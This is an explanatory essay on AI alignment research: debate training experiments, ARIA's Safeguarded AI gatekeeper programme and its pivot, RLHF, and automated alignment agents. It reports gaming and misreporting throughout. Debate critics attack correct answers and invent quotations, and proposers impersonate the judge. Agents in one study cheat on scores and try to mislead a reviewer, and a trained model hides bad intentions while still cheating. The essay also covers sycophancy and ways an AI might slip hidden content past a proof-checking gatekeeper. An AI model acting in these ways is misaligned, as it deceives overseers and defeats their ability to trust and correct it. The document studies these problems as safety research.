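Two researchers on the MATS training programme tried this on some of the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate over 100 training steps, improving more than when the judge set the reward without a critic, but less than when an answer key set it.

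Meanwhile, after about 50 steps of the longer version of the game, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to say in strong language that every solution was inadequate. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree at first and attack only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a more capable judge, but took longer.

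The proposer could keep improving because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. Even a judge that rejects most solutions gives a useful training signal if it rejects wrong ones more often than correct ones. But the reported runs used a single random seed, and the researchers had worked more on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. The gap between the two could be partly due to luck or tuning. The critic's behaviour is more convincing evidence, because it appeared with both judges and follows directly from a rule that rewards the critic for every rejection.

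Google DeepMind ran a larger version, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model gives the feedback. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

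With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap. More importantly, the model's accuracy did not fall after its peak. Developers who have no answer key cannot tell when a model has peaked, so they need a method that keeps it accurate even if they train for too long.

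This worked only after the team limited the critic's length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The team used limits of up to 150 words, though a short limit makes it harder to explain a subtle error. They also tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to nitpick because it was rewarded for attacking.

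With a weaker judge, critics behaved worse, inventing quotations and bluffing in capital letters. Letting the proposer reply undid much of the damage. The team also trained a critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. On this evidence, whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as was hoped in 2018, depends heavily on the judge.

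### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that includes Pfau, looked for a cheaper way to test debate rules before paying for a training run. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. It then simulated training with best-of-n selection, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered those ratings most.

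The study covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. If that held in general, developers could skip the contest between two learning models that the original proposal was built on.

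Kenton and colleagues found some evidence against this in their early experiments, where a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so the proposer cannot learn a trick, such as impersonating the judge, on one problem and use it on every other. A fixed critic might work well enough until the proposer learns such tricks. Arcadia Alignment also says that its results are not conclusive and that critic training might matter on harder questions or under stronger selection.

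Another concern is that the judge can reach the right verdict by believing a false calculation. In one of the study's examples, a program uses a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The critique, which the study presents as an example of a strong one, gives the right answer as 4, and the judge rejected the program with near certainty. The answer is actually 5, because the first move reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. A reward based on verdicts would encourage the critic to produce more false calculations.

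Even without training, a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat a single adviser in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above that level. Some judges below it summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it.

### Failures foreseen and failures found

The theory had named several of these problems, usually in general terms:

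| Problem | What theorists had written | What the experiments added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training does not produce good players | UK AISI listed it as an open gap in 2025 | Small models could not split claims coherently enough to begin |
| Judges make mistakes that debaters can exploit | UK AISI expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts | The actual tricks, including long attacks, invented quotations and posing as the judge |
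| Critics attack correct answers | The prover-estimator rules penalise unjustified doubt | In games without that penalty, critics learned to do it quickly |
| Nobody can find the flaw in an argument | The new protocol exists to deal with this | Nothing yet, because the debates were too short or did not test for it |

The third problem is the best argument for having worked out the full protocol. In prover-estimator debate, Bob loses if he doubts a true subclaim and Alice can show that his estimate is too low. The simpler games left out this rule, and their critics failed in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Those failures therefore don't count against the full protocol, although a judge who is swayed by emphatic language could still get the last round wrong.

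The 150-word limit on the critic came from practice. The theorem gives no reason for such a limit, because it assumes a judge who answers small questions correctly however the debaters phrase them.

None of these experiments combined capable models with the full game. That would require models that can split a research question into relevant subclaims and assign them sensible probabilities, as well as questions with deliberately hidden flaws. Irving said in 2025 that his team hoped to build more datasets of such questions.

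## Safeguarded AI: a funded complete design that changed course

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme launched in 2024, uses proofs differently from the work on debate. Its original design required an AI system to prove that its work was safe before anyone could use that work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs the programme. Its budget is £59 million, according to both ARIA's launch page, *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, and the page in use in late 2026, *Safeguarded AI*.

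### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, started from the limits of testing. Testers can catch a model misbehaving on a list of test questions, but if it behaves well, they learn little about the questions they did not ask. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, called for a guarantee that covers every plausible situation in which a system might start work.

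Under this design, people would keep the most capable AI in a secure facility and never deploy it directly. They would give it a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI's work will affect, and a *safety specification*, which states what must not happen and how small the risk has to be. The AI would return a solution with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof and release only solutions whose proofs passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a *gatekeeper*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a wider family of such designs.

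One of ARIA's examples was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. Suppose the AI's task is to write a controller, a program that decides which power stations and batteries to use. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, would first model how demand and weather vary, how much each line can carry and how quickly each station responds. They would then need a limit on the risk. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that a controller harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing:

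P(harm with the controller, and no harm without it) < 1/10,000

A toy version, with invented numbers, shows what a proof could look like. The grid has n units of spare capacity and blacks out if n reaches zero. With the AI's controller in charge, n rises by one each hour with probability 0.9 and falls by one with probability 0.1. The AI proposes a risk score of (1/9)ⁿ, which equals 1 at a blackout. After an hour, the average score is

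0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/9)ⁿ

which is the same as before. A theorem says that if a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is no greater than its starting value. With five spare units at the start, the chance of a blackout is therefore at most 1 in 59,049, and the controller passes. With four, the limit is 1 in 6,561, and the gatekeeper rejects it. Finding a suitable score for a real grid might be extremely hard, but the checking program only has to confirm that the score meets these conditions. It doesn't need to trust the AI or know how the AI found the score.

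A real grid can't build up spare capacity forever, so its guarantee would cover a fixed period. Engineers would also compare live readings with the world model and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two diverged.

| Part | What it supplies | What it needs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | The ways the grid could plausibly behave | Engineers' knowledge and measurements, in a language that software can check |
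| Safety specification | A definition of harm and an acceptable risk | The terms of the world model, and a legitimate decision about risk |
| Contained AI | A controller and a proof | A model and a specification that are both right |
| Proof checker | A decision to release or reject | Proofs in an agreed format |
| Monitor and backup controller | Safe operation when the model is wrong | Accurate readings, and enough time to switch |

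### From a design to an organisation

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a sceptics' claim. "Scaffolding" was for the claim that nobody can formally define safety in the real world, "Machine learning" for the claim that AI systems with proofs could not compete with ordinary ones, and "Applications" for the claim that no one would use systems with proofs.

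ARIA then issued calls for proposals in these areas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives the budget for software and interfaces, and ARIA's April call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), gives the budget for machine learning. The nine application teams appear in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

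| Area | Work | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding: theory | Define one language for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects |
| Scaffolding: software and interfaces | Build the proof checker and the tools people use to write and review models | £14.2 million for three to six teams |
| Machine learning | Train AI to help write models, reason about them, verify plans and produce controllers | £1 million for up to five teams to plan, then £18 million for one organisation |
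| Applications | Find uses, then build products | Nine teams in the first phase |

Scaffolding also included work by social scientists on how the people affected should decide which risks to accept.

The programme turned its interface assumptions into deadlines. In May 2026 the machine-learning organisation, the toolkit's main customer, would approve its requirements. In September the theorists would hand the finished language to the programmers. A year later the programmers would hand their code to the machine-learning organisation, which would maintain it. Application teams would deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

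ARIA worried that an AI able to meet any specification could also meet a harmful one, so it wanted an organisation with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. In June 2025 it opened a second *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call, for the £18 million award. Applicants could write up to ten pages on technical questions and up to forty on how they would run the organisation. They also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

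The plan had changed a little even before this. The updated edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) moved the first applications work earlier, after readers advised ARIA to learn early what users needed. One of the resulting teams interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. Someone working only on proof methods would have had little reason to conduct those interviews, so here the complete design led to useful work early.

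### Proofs about a model are not proofs about the world

The toy grid also shows the main technical objection. Suppose the true probability that spare capacity falls each hour is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The proof is still correct, but its model of the grid is wrong. With five spare units, the true chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,024, about ten times the limit.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) made this point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about whether a transistor might break. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

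Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme with Dalrymple, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be vague and still be right. Her example was a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers could similarly assume that the grid's spare capacity falls with probability *at most* 0.2 in any hour. A score of (1/4)ⁿ then works for every probability up to 0.2. The grid would need seven spare units instead of five, but the guarantee would hold even if the engineers did not know the exact probability.

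This answers the demand for perfect knowledge. But if the engineers could say only that the probability was at most 0.5, no amount of spare capacity would let them prove the grid safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", thought real problems would usually be like this. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both correct and informative, and described the whole approach as "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair to a field whose main paper was less than a year old and whose test projects had only just received funding.

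Biology is a harder case than the grid. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposed asking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus would be harmless, and nobody would have to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepted that the larger defence system built around it was beyond current abilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said proposals of this kind would need something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

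Critics also doubted that proofs could cover long periods. Ammann replied that they might not have to. Engineers could check, at each step, that the backup controller would still be able to rescue the grid if it took over two steps later. Proofs about the more capable controller would then need to cover only a short stretch at a time, though engineers would still need good evidence that the backup works.

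Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring but said it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring can reveal that it is wrong. But the objection does show that "guaranteed" is a misleading word for the design, since the grid's safety would depend partly on the proof, partly on the sensors and partly on how quickly the backup could take over.

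A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggested requiring a second proof, that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would have almost no way to hide anything. But a grid has many acceptable schedules, so the specification would have to rule out all but one, for example by requiring the cheapest one and adding a rule for ties. A commenter added that the AI might still send signals by varying how long it took to answer.

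Ammann agreed that the approach does not suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. It suits areas that scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates described such closed areas when arguing that the design was feasible, but much more general AI when arguing that it was important. This is the most serious criticism of the design as a complete proposal. Ammann responded that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage and that securing infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That would help, but it would not make a company's general-purpose research agent safe.

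### What ARIA dropped and kept

ARIA quickly decided to stop the £18 million machine-learning award. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. Around that time, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would probably select no one. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and so did the chief executive.

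Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because general models would probably gain many of the needed abilities "by default". ARIA instead decided to expand the toolkit and release it openly, so that AI companies could train their models with it. A proof checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat, since a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test.

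The applications area changed next. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. This plan assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. ARIA said rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong, and it cancelled the larger second phase of applications.

In May, after succeeding Dalrymple as director, Ammann (2026) set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The document gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which the original plan depended on, had become less likely. Dalrymple had argued that rival developers would have reason to cooperate if the safe route took less than 15 years and offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Dalrymple estimated that the safe route was then perceived as taking 30 years and offering 3%, and hoped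 that a successful programme would change this perception to 13 years and 6%. The new plan aims to make society more resilient whether or not developers reach an agreement.

| Part of the programme | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Modelling language, proof software and interfaces | Kept, and expanded with the £18 million |
| Work on how people decide acceptable risks | Kept |
| Machine-learning organisation | Cancelled before the main award |
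| First-phase application projects | Allowed to finish, with possible extensions for a few |
| Second-phase applications in physical systems | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity applications | Added, with £22 million for eight projects |

Power grids are still a possible use, but software comes first. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argued that AI now finds software flaws faster than people can repair them, and that proofs could rule out whole classes of flaws at once. The obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI may reduce that labor. On a 2025 benchmark, general models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, though for only 44% and 27% in two others.

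The call for cybersecurity projects set eight-week cycles, with an independent team attacking the results of each one. Ammann acknowledged that a proof about software still depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware. But the world model is much easier to get right when it mostly describes code. ARIA did not cite the technical objections as a reason for the change, but the change moved the programme towards the work its critics doubted least. Hatfield-Dodds had broadly supported using AI to build verified software, but insisted that this was no substitute for work on AI safety.

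### A failed forecast or a useful division into parts

This was arguably a premature commitment. ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 31% of the budget, for abilities that it later expected to get free from other people's models. It had also built a timetable around an organisation that did not exist, and had asked applicants for proposals of up to 50 pages. The application teams had studied their users to prepare for products that ARIA then decided not to fund. Within about two years, three forecasts had failed or weakened: how fast AI would improve, whether dangerous AI would stay out of public reach, and whether governments and companies might agree on gatekeepers.

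ARIA lost little money, though, because the machine-learning area's planning phase had a budget of £1 million and the £18 million could be spent elsewhere. The agency had also seen the risk. In its April 2025 call, it warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" and asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI.

The more favourable reading is that dividing the design into parts let ARIA drop one and keep the rest. This is true of the toolkit, because theorists could continue working on the modelling language regardless of who trained the AI that would use it, and ARIA did not have to change their contracts.

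ARIA avoided committing £18 million because it paid for planning before research, its managers were willing to stop a competition after people had applied, and the timing was lucky. It had planned to tell the winner by 17 November 2025 and sign a contract within about four weeks. If Dalrymple had reached the same conclusion the following spring, ARIA would already have promised the money to a new non-profit until the end of 2027. Dividing the programme into parts would not have prevented that. ARIA could have kept several designs open, as some engineering projects do, but it had chosen to fund a single machine-learning organisation.

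The parts also depended on each other more than the budget suggests. Cancelling the machine-learning organisation left the toolkit without its planned maintainer, and Ammann's 2026 plan lists maintenance as an open question. The larger applications phase ended only a few months after the machine-learning area, because its main purpose was to demonstrate the gatekeeper. The toolkit survived because it is useful even if nobody builds a gatekeeper.

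The remaining programme is closer to component research. Its teams build tools, try them on current software and adjust every eight weeks. HACMS, an earlier American programme with no plan for advanced AI, had already produced verified helicopter flight software that expert attackers could not break. ARIA could probably have reached its cybersecurity work the same way. But the original design led directly to a language that can describe uncertain physical systems as well as code, which ARIA would otherwise have been less likely to fund. The value of that language depends on whether anyone uses it for something like a power grid, and the programme ends in 2027.

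The change also gave up part of the original safety argument. Dalrymple had written that success in any one area would be valuable, but that showing a path to safe transformative AI would take success in all three. The gatekeeper was meant to let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it. Nobody in the programme is now responsible for building the secure facility or ensuring that only proved solutions leave it. Ammann still plans to avoid trusting AI blindly, but acknowledges that the tools will be more useful if the AI is aligned and reliable. Whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 is listed in the plan as an open question, and the programme depends on other people's alignment research to keep them steerable.

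## Component research: human feedback and automated alignment research

Most alignment researchers already worked on one method at a time, without a complete design, as Safeguarded AI does now. The best argument for working this way is that experiments reveal problems nobody thought to look for. UK AISI's safety case for debate allowed for judges making mistakes, but researchers learned only from a training run that a model would impersonate the judge. Component research also depends on fewer forecasts than ARIA's design did, because a better way of collecting human feedback is useful however fast AI improves.

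Worst-case objections, like those in Christiano's builder and breaker game, can also make people give up on a method too early. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but delivery companies still plan good routes. If Khan and colleagues had thought obfuscated arguments ruled out debate, they would have had no reason to run the experiments in which debate helped judges.

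In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers have better access to what they study than most scientists. They can look at every number inside a model and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. He also asks how much of the knowledge needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors came from ideas that no experiment or proof could check.

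### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known success of component research. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and had them choose the clip closer to what they wanted. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip.

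The choices train a reward model. If r is the score it gives a clip, it predicts people's choices with the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The robot then learns to get high scores while people keep comparing new clips. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the system that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies.

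In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. To limit how far training changed the model, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that answer. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.46 points.

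Even with the penalty, the summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source after 60,000 comparisons. People rated these summaries highly, perhaps because they could easily see that the copied sentences were accurate.

Some of the researchers who had worked on summarising books then used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. In results published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

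This work did not require a complete design for safe advanced AI, but it is not a pure example of research done without one, because Christiano was already thinking about amplification. Reward models later became part of debate and other proposals for supervising stronger systems.

### Which faults people saw coming

Researchers had predicted that AI systems would exploit their rewards, and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed this among the main practical problems in AI safety. It happened in the first experiments on human feedback, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The team added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

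Flattery has a more mixed history. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at a charitable funder, warned that training on approval could produce "sycophants", models that do whatever earns praise. Late in 2022, researchers at Anthropic measured a milder form of this. Their largest models agreed with the view a user had stated on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about language research. They did this even before training on human feedback, so feedback was not the only cause. A year later, another Anthropic study found that people tended to favor agreement when choosing between answers.

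This work did not prevent GPT-4o from flattering users after OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery.

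Deployment therefore revealed how severe the flattery could become and what could trigger it. Researchers had known about the problem for more than two years, and anyone could have tested for it. But nothing linked this research to the decision to release the model. A complete alignment proposal might have done so by listing what the people who approve a release need to know, but so might a longer checklist.

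### Agents that search for fixes

By 2026, AI agents could do much of this kind of work. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper explaining it and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a more capable model or train on the test questions, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

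The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. This mean is high only when a method makes progress on every benchmark. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%.

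The best methods made progress on all ten failures, as the figures from Chen and colleagues show:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has reason to know is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
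| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

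The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, the same fault that OpenAI had struggled with.

The team kept one further benchmark per failure hidden from the agents to check that the models had not just learned the benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The team also used Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents situations that might tempt the trained model to misbehave, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, the gains did not carry over, so much of the success probably came from people's choice of benchmarks.

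The methods also worked on larger models. The agents developed their method for reducing deception on Gemma-2-2B. The team then used it to train Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times as large, and that model also became less deceptive on the hidden benchmark. This is useful evidence that the method doesn't depend on one model, but 9 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026.

### How the agents compared with researchers

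Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for instance, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

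The comparison was unequal, as acknowledged in the study. The researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents could try more than a hundred methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The comparison mostly shows the value of trying many times, and is weaker evidence about who has better ideas.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the team removed the literature survey, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. Starting the agents from one of the researchers' ideas made no clear difference, perhaps because the survey had already given them similar ideas.

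Cost may matter more than any of this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the cost of the chip, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### What the scores missed

According to the web page summary of Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But in results reported in an appendix, the chosen method lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost capabilities let these methods through because it used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

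Each drop could be due to chance, but if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten would fall is about one in a thousand. This is a small example of parts affecting each other, since fixing one fault made the models slightly worse at something else, even though every method counted as a success when tested separately.

A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is worded more carefully. The new title drops "reliably", and the abstract describes the researchers' methods as "one-shot".

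The team also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating. The count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

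In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best method had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method used about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 assistant. But here the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri no longer served as an independent test. The result also covers only the ten failures and does not show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released version.

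### Cheap experiments and designs that are hard to grade

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, gives another reason for caution. Nine AI agents had to train a larger model using only a smaller model's unreliable labels, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. A score of 0 means doing no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means matching the large model trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

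When the team tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point and could have been chance. They suspected they had not adapted the idea well. They concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

Carlsmith's essay helps to explain which work this leaves for people. He sorts research by how others can judge it:

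- Some research has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks.
- Some works like normal science. There may be no single score, but people can run more experiments or check the mathematics.
- Conceptual research has neither of these when people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it.

He puts the 2018 papers on amplification and debate in the conceptual group, along with work on eliciting latent knowledge and the writing of safety cases. This grouping reflects research at a particular time. Debate, for example, became easier to evaluate once language models could argue well enough for experiments.

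Most complete proposals are therefore among the hardest alignment work to automate safely. An agent can write many designs for overseeing a superhuman system, but nobody has a reliable way to pick the best one. Training an agent on people's opinions of the designs would teach it to write convincing ones, whether or not they worked.

As measurable work becomes easier to automate, human time is probably better spent deciding what to measure and how the parts fit together. Writing complete proposals is one way to do this, and agents could test the proposals' assumptions. For instance, agents could run the stability experiments that UK AISI asked for. The checks that Guan and Hou suggest running before training a prover and estimator would also suit agents well.

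Experiments that are easy to run could produce a great deal of evidence about whatever is easy to score, and people could mistake the quantity for thoroughness. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even tasks that look easy to check involve many small judgements. An agent asked to test whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the name that it is being tested. They also expect agents to start inventing their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of these would affect all later research that relied on it.

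Carlsmith is more hopeful, and thinks automated experiments could improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model, with some method of oversight, to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

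These experiments would be worth running, but each has a known answer, unlike the question of whether a system much more capable than people is safe. Carlsmith accepts that mistakes about that question could have far worse consequences than mistakes in ordinary AI research, where people can usually try again.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks all this effort is misdirected. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this method is enough to align AI, humanity will probably survive anyway. He thinks researchers should work on the cases where it is not enough, because most of the danger is there.

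Trial and error could fail because AI improves too suddenly, or because a system behaves well in order to deceive people. Wentworth also stresses more ordinary reasons. If a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages, some will fix bugs, but others will make the program fail silently. The manager sees fewer errors, while customers have as many problems as before. He argues that RLHF has the same problem, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person giving feedback.

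People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner shares the plans, having never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run better, but the harm took decades to become clear, so no short laboratory test would have shown it.

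There is good evidence that human feedback can hide problems. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested models before and after RLHF and found that it made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with a few minutes to check each answer became more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points on questions about stories and 18 on programming problems.

But this was also an experiment, and it revealed the hidden problem because the researchers had the correct answers and could see that people were being fooled. Carlsmith cites a similar result from 2025, in which a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning stopped expressing them but kept cheating. Unlike Wentworth's essay, he distinguishes training a model to pass a test from holding the test back to check the result. The August study did the latter with its hidden benchmarks.

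Experiments of this kind need an independent way to find out the truth. They would not have helped the owner of the fusion generator, who never asked the right question. A complete design might have helped, because its designers have to say what could go wrong once people use the system, though they can overlook things too.

### Whether the two kinds of world are separate

Wentworth's argument also depends on there being few cases where trial and error works only if researchers do more of it than companies would have done anyway. Readers objected that there might be many such cases. RLHF could turn out to work because people had spent years improving it, or it could fail early enough for them to find something better.

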